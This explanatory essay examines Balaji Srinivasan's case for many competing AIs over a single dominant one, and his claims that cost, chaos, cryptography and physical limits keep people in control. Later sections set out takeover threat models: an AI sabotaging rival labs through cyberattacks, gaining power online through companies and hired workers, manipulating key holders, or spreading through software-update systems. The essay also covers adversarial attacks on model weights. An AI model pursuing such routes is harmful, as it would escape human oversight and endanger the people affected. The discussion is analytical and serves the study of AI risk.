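# Balaji Srinivasan's case for many decentralized AIs and against state control

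## Who is Balaji Srinivasan, and what ideas did he bring to AI?

Balaji Srinivasan is an American-born investor and writer who expects rival groups to have many powerful AI systems, none of them in charge. He calls this polytheistic AI and contrasts it with monotheistic AI, the expectation that a single all-powerful system will emerge. He argues in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, an essay on his site, that cost, mathematics and the need for people to write prompts and check results all limit AI, so that it multiplies its user's ability and does not act independently. He also distrusts the governments that want to regulate AI. In Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, a podcast interview from December 2023, he says that they "don't care about AI safety" and that "what they care about is AI control."

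Srinivasan developed much of this thinking before ChatGPT existed, and he applied it to companies, currencies and countries before he applied it to AI. His arguments about AI are hard to follow without that history.

### From genomics to crypto

Srinivasan earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and a master's in chemical engineering at Stanford, according to the biography that Tim Ferriss (2021) printed with a podcast transcript. He also taught there, including a 2013 online course that reached more than 250,000 students. In 2007 he co-founded his first notable company, Counsyl, which tested prospective parents for inherited disease and sold for $375 million in 2018. He learned enough biology through this work to read the early papers on COVID-19 himself. He also became a critic of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and the first Trump administration considered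 him to lead the agency.

In 2013 Srinivasan joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as a general partner. Preethi Kasireddy, a former colleague, told CoinDesk (2020) that he had a huge influence on the firm's decision to go deeper into cryptocurrency. His own cryptocurrency startup began with bitcoin hardware and later became a service that paid people to answer email. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought it in 2018, and he was Coinbase's chief technology officer from April 2018 to May 2019. In December 2023 he launched his own venture fund, with Coinbase's chief executive among the investors.

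Srinivasan repeatedly draws on two crypto technologies when he talks about AI. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. A private key is a secret number whose holder alone can sign messages or control a digital asset or device. In 2020 he described to CoinDesk a "ledger of record", perhaps twenty years away, that would let people agree on the data even if they disagreed about everything else. According to the profile, a blockchain entry proves that somebody holding a certain key signed certain data at a certain time, but the data may still be false. This limitation applies to all his later uses of the idea.

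### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people in a declining company or country have two main responses. They can try to change it from within (voice) or leave for an alternative (exit). Srinivasan based his talk *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit* on this distinction. He gave it in October 2013 at an event that the startup funder Y Combinator holds for founders.

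His opening example was Google. He said Larry Page and Sergey Brin could not have reformed Microsoft by joining it, because it already had 26,000 employees, so they founded a competitor, and Microsoft then copied what worked. He saw the same choice between reforming and leaving in other cases. A programmer unhappy with a piece of open-source software can submit a correction or start a rival version. He also applied the idea to countries, saying the United States had become "the Microsoft of nations". A citizen can vote or emigrate, as Srinivasan's father did from India.

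In the talk, Srinivasan also named an opponent, the "Paper Belt" of four cities that ran postwar America: Boston with its universities, New York with publishing and finance, Los Angeles with film and music, and Washington with laws. He argued that Silicon Valley was taking over the business of all four cities, and that they would blame it for the unemployment that followed. He thought arguing back would not be enough, and fighting would be foolish because "they have aircraft carriers; we don't". Technologists should instead build "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology", he said, and let everyone else watch how it did. He saw exit as a matter of degree, and counted reading Reddit instead of watching television as a small form of it.

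In an aside that listed Uber, Airbnb and Bitcoin, Srinivasan said it was no longer clear that the US government could ban something it wanted to ban. His later case against state control of AI relies heavily on this idea.

Others shared Srinivasan's attraction to exit. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *No Exit Opportunities*, finds it in Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market and in October 2012 was setting his users readings from the libertarian philosopher Murray Rothbard. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, is an earlier and closer precedent. They predicted that encrypted electronic money would carry wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors, and that governments would have to compete for residents much as firms compete for customers. Srinivasan made a similar argument in his 2013 talk, saying that with Bitcoin "capital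 controls become packet filtering", meaning that a state could stop money leaving only by blocking internet traffic. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote chiefly about rich, mobile individuals, and Srinivasan's next project was about groups.

### How an online community becomes a country

That project was the network state, the subject of his 2022 book *The Network State*. An early essay with the same title, published on his former site 1729, defines it partly as "a polity that prizes exit above voice". The fuller definition in *On Network States*, a chapter of the book, requires a founder, a shared moral idea, a cryptocurrency, land in many places, and enough people and property to win some diplomatic recognition.

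*The Network State in One Thousand Words* sets out seven steps to building a network state. A founder starts an online community and gains legitimacy because people choose to follow. The members organize into a "network union" that can act together for their benefit. They begin to meet in person, gradually for longer and in larger numbers, while building an internal economy in cryptocurrency. Once they have trust and savings, they jointly fund apartments, houses and even towns. They link these scattered places into an archipelago, which members enter with a cryptographic passport. They run a census on a blockchain so that sceptics can check the population, income and property. Last, they ask an existing government for recognition, then negotiate towards sovereignty.

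Most of this needs only consent and money, but recognition needs a government's agreement. In practice, so does land, since every apartment stands on some state's territory. Malaysia closed the Network School, Srinivasan's own campus for such communities, in July 2026. The next month, the Israeli business daily Globes published an account of how an existing country had stood in the way of a new one. In *No Country for Tech Bros*, a report on Srinivasan's annual conference, Sam Venis (2026) still treats him as the public face of Silicon Valley secessionism.

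Srinivasan told Cognitive Revolution that he could imagine an AI at the centre of each civilization, coordinating the people around it. In this picture, every successful community would pay for and run its own AI, so a world with many communities would have many AIs.

### Three centres of power

In the same interview he predicted who would control AI. He said American dominance, which he dated roughly from 1991 to 2021, was giving way to a world with three poles, which he labelled NYT, CCP and BTC, after the New York Times, the Chinese Communist Party and bitcoin. The labels stand for US technology under US regulation, Chinese technology under Chinese control, and global, decentralized technology that neither country controls.

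Srinivasan thought each pole had its own advantage. The United States was still very strong in software, though regulation and local opposition held it back in the physical world. China could order its whole population onto one payment system and one set of apps, which would give it the largest and cleanest data, and it could put robots on the street quickly. The decentralized pole could ignore copyright and train on every film, song and book. Srinivasan wanted India to host this work. Indian drug makers had disregarded Western patents and built an industry on generic medicines, and he hoped the country would do the same with "generic AI".

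Srinivasan expected the money to come from crypto fortunes. He thought that if bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their wealth to crypto, and that they would obey neither Washington nor Beijing. That has not happened so far. Bitcoin fell below $41,000 on 5 December 2026, about half its level a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

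A second difficulty with the third pole is that its AI depends on open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which a developer publishes so that anyone can download and run it. When Srinivasan described the three poles, the most widely used open weights came from Meta, an American company under American law. The third pole therefore relies partly on companies in the other two, which can stop publishing their weights.

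He allowed for overlaps between the poles. He placed Apple between the American and Chinese poles because it manufactured in China, and the exchange Binance between the Chinese and decentralized poles. He described effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible, as "on the boundary" of US and decentralized technology.

That is close to his own position, though he leans further towards decentralization. He says most people would consider him a techno-optimist, and he has kept ties to a16z since leaving his job there. The firm's general partners Erik Torenberg and Martin Casado interviewed him for The a16z Show's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), and in his essay on polytheistic AI he refers readers to a podcast with the same two men for the full discussion. Torenberg interviewed him again for a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification*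 (2026). He and the firm both invest in crypto, and both stand to gain if governments leave new technology alone. That is a good reason to check his claims, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Srinivasan argues against "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI may well cause human extinction. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for Cognitive Revolution, reports that Srinivasan does expect massive economic and social disruption from AI. But he doubts that there will be a machine people cannot turn off, at least for a long while.

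### A pandemic and a bet

As an investor, Srinivasan once said, "predicting the future is kind of my job". Two of his public predictions are specific enough to score.

On 30 January 2020, a week after China locked down Wuhan, Srinivasan asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus was the pandemic that health experts had long feared. CoinDesk compares this with what Americans were reading that week, including a BuzzFeed article that told them to worry about the flu. He then urged San Francisco to cancel its Chinese New Year parade, which went ahead on 8 February. The city was in lockdown by mid-March. Marc Cenedella (2022), an admirer who runs a jobs site, counts seven correct predictions out of seven in the January thread, including the spread of face masks and remote work. Srinivasan was more modest, telling him he had thought many of these things were likely if the virus was as important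 as it might be.

He was right about this early, and against official opinion. But that does not support his side over the other on AI, because some of the people he disagrees with were early too. By 17 February 2020 Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known doomer, was asking how markets should react to a pandemic that was obviously coming.

Three years later, Srinivasan made a prediction that proved wrong. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and on 16 March a pseudonymous Twitter user, James Medlock, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Srinivasan accepted the next day. According to The Block (2023), Medlock was to buy one bitcoin, and Srinivasan would pay him $1 million if its price had not reached $1 million after 90 days. Bitcoin was then trading at about $27,000, according to The Daily Hodl's *Balaji Srinivasan Pays Out $1,500,000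 To Close Bitcoin Bet* (2023), so its price had to rise about 37-fold for Srinivasan to win.

He gave his reasons on 18 March in a live Twitter discussion, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Balaji Srinivasan's bitsignal* (2023). He argued that the Federal Reserve had promised low interest rates and then raised them fast, which cut the value of the bonds that banks had bought, and that accounting rules let the banks leave those losses out of their headline figures. He concluded that hundreds of banks were insolvent, that the Fed would print money to save them, and that "Bitcoin is the exit". The losses were real, but his main figure was weaker evidence than he made it sound. The number of small banks with a capital ratio below 5 percent had gone from 4 to 333 in six months, but a bank below that level has little capital to absorb losses and isn't necessarily insolvent. He also warned that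 anyone holding short-term US government debt would "get killed in 2023", but that debt paid around 5 percent interest and returned the principal.

Economists had objected immediately. Noah Smith, in *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars*, called the outcome incredibly unlikely, and Quartz reports that he also argued hyperinflation might wipe out bitcoin too. Medlock told Quartz that a banking crisis could even lower prices, because lost deposits reduce demand.

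Srinivasan conceded the bet on 2 May, about halfway through its 90-day term, with bitcoin near $28,500. He paid $1.5 million, split equally among Medlock, the charity GiveDirectly and developers of Bitcoin's software. When the 90 days ended, the price was about 3 percent below where it had started. From its December 2026 price, bitcoin would still have to rise about 24-fold to reach $1 million.

In *The Fiat Crisis*, Srinivasan explained that he had spent the money on "a provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy. The arithmetic gives this some support. Someone who simply expected bitcoin to reach $1 million could have bought 37 bitcoins with the same stake and, if right, made about $36 million, compared with $1 million from the bet. In the same post, he gave a 10 percent chance that the United States would default within months, 70 percent within years, 19 percent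 within decades, and a 1 percent chance that it would last for centuries. The months have passed without a default. His 70 percent forecast is harder to judge because he counted money printing as a form of default.

Two cases are too few to show how often he is right, but in both he noticed trouble that officials were playing down. A virus spreads whatever the authorities say about it, while a bank run can stop once a government guarantees the deposits, as the US government did for Silicon Valley Bank's customers within days of its failure. He was right about the banks' losses but underestimated the state's ability to contain them. This is a reason for caution about his AI forecasts, several of which predict that states will be unable to do certain things.

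Both predictions were also warnings, but on the question of extinction Srinivasan offers reassurance. Someone who is good at spotting neglected dangers may not be as good at judging which to dismiss. Unlike the bet, his main claims about AI have no odds or deadlines. He gave the exact date of his 2023 views because the field "moves so fast", and in his essay on polytheistic AI he concedes that someone may yet overcome the limits he describes.

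## Why does he expect many AIs rather than one, and would that be safe?

Srinivasan's slogan "AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic" combines three separate claims. The factual claim is that many groups have built models of similar ability and nobody has a large lead. The cultural claim is that the fear of a single all-powerful AI comes from Western religion, and that India and China will build AIs of their own. The strategic claim is that rival groups, each with its own AI, will keep one another in check. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A world with many AIs could still be very dangerous, and a fear with religious roots could still be justified.

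### From many gods to many models

In the December 2023 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan based much of his argument on culture. He told Labenz that writing about AI risk was "extremely Abrahamic", meaning it assumed one god, as Judaism, Christianity and Islam do. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Srinivasan compared this to a vengeful God turning people into pillars of salt. He thought India, with its many gods, was more comfortable with decentralization, and for Western listeners he gave the example of Zeus and Hera. He said everyone would have their own AI gods and "there'll be war of the gods".

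His point about China doesn't depend on religion. He expected Chinese leaders to do with AI what they had already done with social media and electric cars, which was to make sure that the country had its own and that they held "root" over them, the administrator's access that gives full control of a computer. The world would then have at least an American AI and a Chinese one, and later an Indian one. He also thought American AI might divide by party, with Elon Musk's Grok as "Red AI" and OpenAI and DeepMind as "Blue AI".

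A state's demand for control is a better argument than the story of the pillars of salt. It is a practical reason to expect at least two AIs, though it doesn't show that there will be many. The story isn't evidence about whether a single AI will emerge, though it may explain why some people fear one. It also fits China badly, since Srinivasan describes the Chinese model as one government and one leader for a whole civilization.

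By 2025, Srinivasan had moved from forecasting many AIs to observing them. He opens his essay on polytheistic AI by writing that "we empirically observe" many models from many factions, all with similar capabilities and no "huge lead" for the best one. That observation could go out of date. The essay drops his earlier references to India and Zeus, keeps the pillars of salt half-jokingly, and replaces the war of the gods with a "balance of power". He hadn't given up on culture, which he discussed on The a16z Show in July 2025.

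### Does AI spread power or concentrate it?

In the essay, Srinivasan also calls AI "empirically decentralizing", though he limits the claim to "right now" and qualifies it with "arguably". He points to the large number of AI companies, how much more a small team can do with the right tools, and the many good open models on the way.

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had argued the opposite in a debate at Stanford with Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. "Crypto is libertarian, AI is communist," he said, according to Grabien's *Peter Thiel*. He gave his reasons in a speech that Boing Boing (2019) quotes, associating AI with "big data, centralized databases, surveillance" and comparing it to the eye of Sauron, the all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*.

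Srinivasan's essay contradicts this without mentioning Thiel, but it is about how many people can build AI or do more with it. Thiel is worried about what a government can do with AI once it has everyone's data. Even if hundreds of companies sold good models, a police state could buy one and use it to watch its citizens. Srinivasan accepted part of this concern in 2023, when he called Chinese AI "ultra centralized", with more monitoring and less privacy than the American kind.

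In the same interview he described another force for concentration, which the essay leaves out. A company with millions of user sessions, such as the design-software firm Figma or the drone maker DJI, can train a good model much more easily because it has data that nobody else can get.

His case for small teams has some support. On The Network State Podcast's *Jeremy Howard on Fast.ai* (2025), Howard told him how fast.ai, a teaching and research project that he and his wife funded themselves, beat Google in a contest to train an image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Howard's team shrank the contest's pictures from 224 pixels on each side to 64 for the first 90 percent of the training, which cut the number of pixels about twelvefold, and used larger pictures only at the end. Srinivasan found the result "a little surprising", and mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently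 brought costs down too. But large companies can soon copy a trick like this. Howard says Google published a paper that credited fast.ai, and a large company that learns to train more cheaply still has more computers to train on.

When a user of X asked in March 2025 why China was putting so much effort into open source, Srinivasan responded that it meant to destroy the American technology industry, according to Benzinga's *¿Está China planeando destruir la tecnología de EE. UU.?*. Free models threaten that industry because companies can't charge much for a model when a similar one is free. If he is right, though, China will keep releasing open models only as long as doing so serves its trade strategy.

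### How far ahead are the leaders?

His claim of convergence holds up well for the models that the public can use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap hasn't closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026.

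Other measurements put the gap a little higher. The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. The private figure is probably fairer, because a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. None of these gaps is the "huge lead" that Srinivasan rules out.

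But they all compare released models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that one of them, a research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. People inside both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. If they stop, the public scores could show a three-month gap while the real gap kept growing. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier in private.

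This weakens the claim that everyone has converged, but it doesn't support the idea of a single ruler, since at least two companies have such models. It suggests a small group of leaders, with everyone else some distance behind.

The decentralized pole, which once relied on Meta for open models, would now depend heavily on China, the country that Srinivasan considers the most centralized of the three. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), lists four important open models from 2023, which came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and four from 2026, all from China. Beijing can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it could block the next one, and a group that kept running the old one would fall further behind every month. The American supply isn't guaranteed either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before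 deciding against it.

### Would open weights make AI safer?

Srinivasan argued in 2023 that open weights were a safety measure in themselves. His argument starts from adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. For example, a model can classify a picture as a dog with high confidence when a person sees a giraffe. Someone who has the weights can calculate how the model will react to each small change in the input, and can keep adjusting the input until the model fails. Srinivasan's stated conjecture was that this would always work, which would let people stop a dangerous AI with a few "power words".

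He and Labenz discussed how researchers at FAR AI, a safety organization, had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would defeat easily. Labenz added that he knew of no AI architecture that reliably resisted such attacks.

However, this defence works only against an AI whose weights the defenders have. A group that wanted to dominate the others would keep its weights secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their strongest models. The defenders would also have to get the input to the AI while it was running, and its operator could have retrained it by then. The method also helps attackers because, as Labenz pointed out, access to the weights makes it easier to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

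Srinivasan also made a simpler argument, that "proliferation is good" because if everybody has a powerful AI, nobody gains an advantage from it. Labenz agreed that proliferation had been good so far, and that Meta's release of Llama 2 had helped researchers who study how models work. But he worried about much stronger models, which he compared to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. If COVID-19 did escape from a government laboratory, he argued, nobody would respond by sending a pathogen-engineering kit to every home in the world and hoping that people used it to find life-saving drugs.

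Srinivasan conceded that "just because a is bad does not mean that b is good", but argued that it matters who does the restricting. Ten founders may pitch the same social network, he said, but only one of them will build Facebook. Similarly, a promise to protect people from AI is only as good as the government that makes it, and he thought asking the American and Chinese governments was an extremely bad option. This may be a good reason to distrust regulators, but it doesn't answer Labenz, because handing out the kits becomes more dangerous if governments are too incompetent to prevent misuse.

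Earlier in the conversation he came closer to a direct answer, saying that the human immune system is very good at fighting new viruses. Yet he also held the two governments responsible for "killing millions of people with novel pathogen". The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but the disease did kill millions of people whose immune systems failed to protect them.

Equal access to AI cancels an advantage only where defence can keep up with attack, and it may not always do so. In an October 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's makers had already repaired the flaws and published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker only had to act before the update arrived.

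### Could a small lead grow into a large one?

The strategic claim also holds only if no AI gets far ahead of the others. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses the same two labels as Srinivasan and asks what would have to happen for one AI to overtake all the others permanently. The usual answer is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself, the improved version is better at making further improvements, and so on.

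Millidge argues that this produces a single winner only if the AI's capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If everyone's capability doubles every *T* months, a group that is *L* months ahead is always 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival, so the same lead matters more when the doubling time is shorter. With a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is six months, 8 times if it is one month, and about 8,000 times if it is one week.

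Millidge leans weakly towards the slower case. Training a new model takes three to six months, so a three-month lead allows at most one extra round of training. New chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive, and each further improvement seems to need a larger increase in resources. He admits that an AI might get around some of these limits by learning as it works or by improving the software around the model, since neither requires training a new one.

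A lead could also compound more slowly, through business. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and argues that long-term success depends on revenue. More users would then mean better models and more money to build the next ones. Srinivasan saw much the same advantage in Figma and DJI.

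A leading AI might not need to outgrow its rivals if it could cripple them. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack, in which the AI could break into competing laboratories and delete their models or introduce small errors that nobody notices. He believes defenders usually have the edge in cybersecurity, but suspects that a true superintelligence would be very good at attack. Open weights would help because no attacker could easily find and destroy every downloaded copy, although the surviving copies would be older and weaker. Millidge also expects the weaker AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatened to dominate, as countries have often done.

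Srinivasan relies on the physical world to slow a leading AI down and give its rivals time to respond. But an AI could gain a great deal of power without a body. It could open companies and bank accounts online, hire remote workers, and send designs to factories to be built. Building its own factories and robots might take months, and it could spend those months sabotaging its rivals. The delay protects the balance of power only if the rivals survive online long enough to benefit from it.

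### Could many AIs do harm without a ruler?

If Srinivasan is right that no AI will ever dominate, people could learn from their mistakes, which Millidge sees as a real benefit. The makers of a single supreme AI would have to get its goals right the first time, whereas a badly designed AI among many would soon face better ones. Some AIs could even be hostile without causing a catastrophe, much as an orderly society survives having criminals, as long as most AIs behave well and defence is about as strong as attack.

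He also describes how such a world could go wrong. An AI that spends effort helping people has less left for its own growth than one that doesn't. Over time, AIs that ignore people would tend to outcompete the others, even if all of them had started out well disposed. Their values might also drift as they learned from one another, and most changes would take them further from what humans want. All of this could happen without any AI planning it. Millidge calls his ideas highly speculative, and in a later talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he returns to how human values might survive the competition.

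Labenz put a version of this to Srinivasan in 2023, saying that humans have driven most of their victims to extinction by changing the environment rather than by hunting them. Srinivasan replied that some combinations of humans and AI would outcompete others and that people would lose their jobs, which he considered part of the "normal world". He pointed out that about 40 percent of Americans worked in farming in 1900, and that other work later replaced those jobs. That comparison assumes employers will go on needing people. Farm workers found other jobs because factories and offices couldn't run without them, whereas in the competition Millidge describes, AIs gain by leaving people out.

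Even if every AI stays under human control, groups of people may still fight each other. Srinivasan writes in his essay that "killer AI is already here, and it's called drones", and that every country is pursuing it. A balance of power can keep any one of those countries from ruling the rest, but it has never guaranteed peace.

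## Why does he think AI cannot take control from people?

A balance of power among AIs would do people little good if people lost control of the AIs, but Srinivasan doesn't expect that to happen soon. In his essay, he calls today's systems "constrained AI" and lists four constraints. AI costs money to run, and every model has competitors. People have to prompt it and check its work. It can't solve certain equations. And it relies on people to observe their surroundings and type in what they see.

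He accepts that this could change. In a shorter list from June 2025, which Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* reprints, he says it would take AI that prompts itself, verifies its own work and copies itself in the physical world. As of late 2026, AI often prompts itself and checks much of its own work, but it can't yet build the machines it runs on.

### How much of a task still needs a person?

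Srinivasan says that AI works "middle-to-middle". A person describes the task and checks the result, and AI speeds up only the work in between, so businesses end up spending money on prompting and verifying. In his April 2026 interview with a16z, he argued that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to verify. Hiring, which he discussed on The a16z Show the same month, is an example. An applicant can produce a polished letter in seconds, but the employer still needs time to find out whether it is true.

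Srinivasan thinks AI is better at pictures and screen designs than at text and back-end code, because a person can check a picture at a glance but has to read through the code.

He concludes that AI is "amplified intelligence", which multiplies the ability of whoever uses it. A clever user writes more exact prompts and spots more errors. He told Cognitive Revolution that AI wouldn't become another Elon Musk, but that people working with AI might produce 20 or 30 more people like him. He sees nothing new in people depending on tools. He cited a theory that cooking did part of our ancestors' digestion outside the body and freed energy for bigger brains.

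Labenz responded with cases where the person added nothing. In chess, the best player was once a human, then a human with a computer, and is now a computer alone. In a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases, AI alone made better diagnoses than doctors using the AI. Srinivasan welcomed the prospect of cheap medicine and answered, "you're prompting it still." Somebody does have to enter the symptoms, but if a doctor's involvement makes the diagnosis worse, the AI isn't multiplying the doctor's skill.

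Recent tests of office work support Srinivasan's case. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee on any task. They included the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

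The best evidence against him comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. He moved its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days as the only engineer, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated each file, and at least two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, then read outputs and corrected the process when it failed. Early on, the copies kept disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude forbid the commands responsible.

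Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But the program is in use, and Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Sumner's account implied. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed.

Sumner still chose the project's goal and decided when to accept the result. But AI did most of the checking in between, although Srinivasan writes that current agents can't properly verify outputs. The work was also back-end code, which he thinks takes a lot of work to check. Bun's existing test suite made more than a million checks automatically, so nobody had to read every line.

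The cost of the rewrite also weakens his argument that AI has an economic limit. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year without AI. AI can therefore be expensive and still cost much less than paying people to do the same work.

People may also stop checking AI's work even if it still needs checking. By Srinivasan's own economic reasoning, if AI makes everything else cheap, human checking becomes the largest remaining cost. Competition then gives companies a reason to cut the human checkers his argument relies on.

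### What does chaos put out of reach?

In 2023 Srinivasan addressed the fear that a superintelligence could think for the equivalent of a million years and then make one unbeatable move. He replied that some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon grow into large ones, so nobody can predict them for long.

Suppose the error in forecasting a system doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some limit. The forecast then stays useful for log₂(limit ÷ starting error) days. If the starting error is a thousandth of the limit, that is about 10 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Each million-fold improvement in measuring the starting point adds only about 20 days, because twenty doublings multiply the error by roughly a million. Srinivasan suggested that people could deliberately build systems like this to make them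 "AI immune".

The mathematics is sound, and it does rule out a single move whose success depends on the details of a chaotic system far in the future. But it limits human forecasters just as much. An AI that can forecast 30 days ahead will beat people who can forecast 10, even though neither can forecast a year ahead. The AI could also keep revising its plan. Srinivasan said that people have to react to chaotic systems in real time, but computers react faster. Many useful predictions also don't depend on the chaotic details. People in Chicago know they will need a coat next January, even though nobody can yet forecast the weather for a given day that month.

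He made a similar point about markets, saying that AI does best where the rules stay the same, as in chess or English grammar. In a market, other traders notice a winning strategy and start trading against it. This does make trading hard for AI, but human traders face the same difficulty.

### Can cryptography lock AI out?

Srinivasan's other mathematical limit on AI is cryptography. He writes that "AI is probabilistic while crypto is deterministic". A language model chooses words by probability, and a nearly right answer is often good enough. A digital signature, however, is either valid or invalid, and anyone can check it with the public key that matches the signer's private key. A guess that gets most of the private key right can't produce a valid signature. So he says AI can pass the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, but it can't fake a balance on a blockchain.

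He associates AI with digital abundance and crypto with digital scarcity. AI makes text, pictures and voices almost free to produce, including fakes. Crypto creates digital objects that nobody can duplicate, and he told Labenz that "an AI can't mint more Bitcoin". A politician could also use cryptography to sign a genuine video, so that viewers could treat unsigned ones with suspicion.

Cryptography might also help people supervise AI. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Labenz mentioned that a company could use one to prove which model it had run while keeping the model's weights secret. Srinivasan admitted that such proofs still took a lot of computing power.

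Srinivasan overstates his case when he writes in his essay that AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are secure. Their security depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. That assumption would fail if every problem whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve, which mathematicians write as P = NP. Srinivasan conceded in 2023 that a proof of P = NP would break some of his argument. But a cipher can fail without such a proof, because someone may find a fast way to solve the particular problem it uses.

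AI has begun to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude had helped researchers find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because anyone could run the code and watch it recover keys. The AES result was harder to check and still needed human experts, which fits Srinivasan's point about the effort verification takes.

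On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, which use different mathematics. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but they now planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

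Bitcoin's signatures depend on the mathematics of elliptic curves, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify whether elliptic curves are affected. So nobody outside a small group knows how much of Srinivasan's argument still holds. His slogan that "crypto is roughly what AI can't do" is already too strong. If everyone moves to the new standards in time, cryptography could still limit AI, but it would depend on new assumptions that are also unproved.

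Even perfect encryption can't stop an AI from fooling a key's owner. If the AI persuades the owner to approve a payment, the signature is valid and the money is gone. Srinivasan told Labenz that keys are hard to look after because they have to be both secure, so that nobody else can use them, and available, so that the owner can. He credits crypto wallets with solving this, because people who stand to lose money take care of their keys. But an owner who can use a key at any moment can be talked into using it. An AI could also hold a key of its own, and cryptography would then protect its money from us.

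### What is the actuator?

Srinivasan told Labenz that if he could ask doomers one question, it would be "what is the actuator?" An actuator turns a computer's output into physical action. He wanted to know what would physically strike the victim. He could think of only two answers: a person acting on an AI's instructions, or a robot. He dismissed the idea that an AI might invent molecular machines to do it, because decades of theory had produced nothing close to them.

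He first argued that people can shut an AI down. They can cut the power or pour water on the hardware, and Apple, Google and Microsoft can send an update that deletes a hostile program from a billion devices. He said Bitcoin is the nearest thing to software that nobody can turn off, and it runs only because millions of people keep it running.

Both examples also support the view that AI could take control. An update system that reaches a billion devices could remove a hostile AI, but it could spread one just as effectively if the AI gained control of it. Bitcoin shows that a program with no one in charge and no physical body can get people around the world to buy and power machines by paying them.

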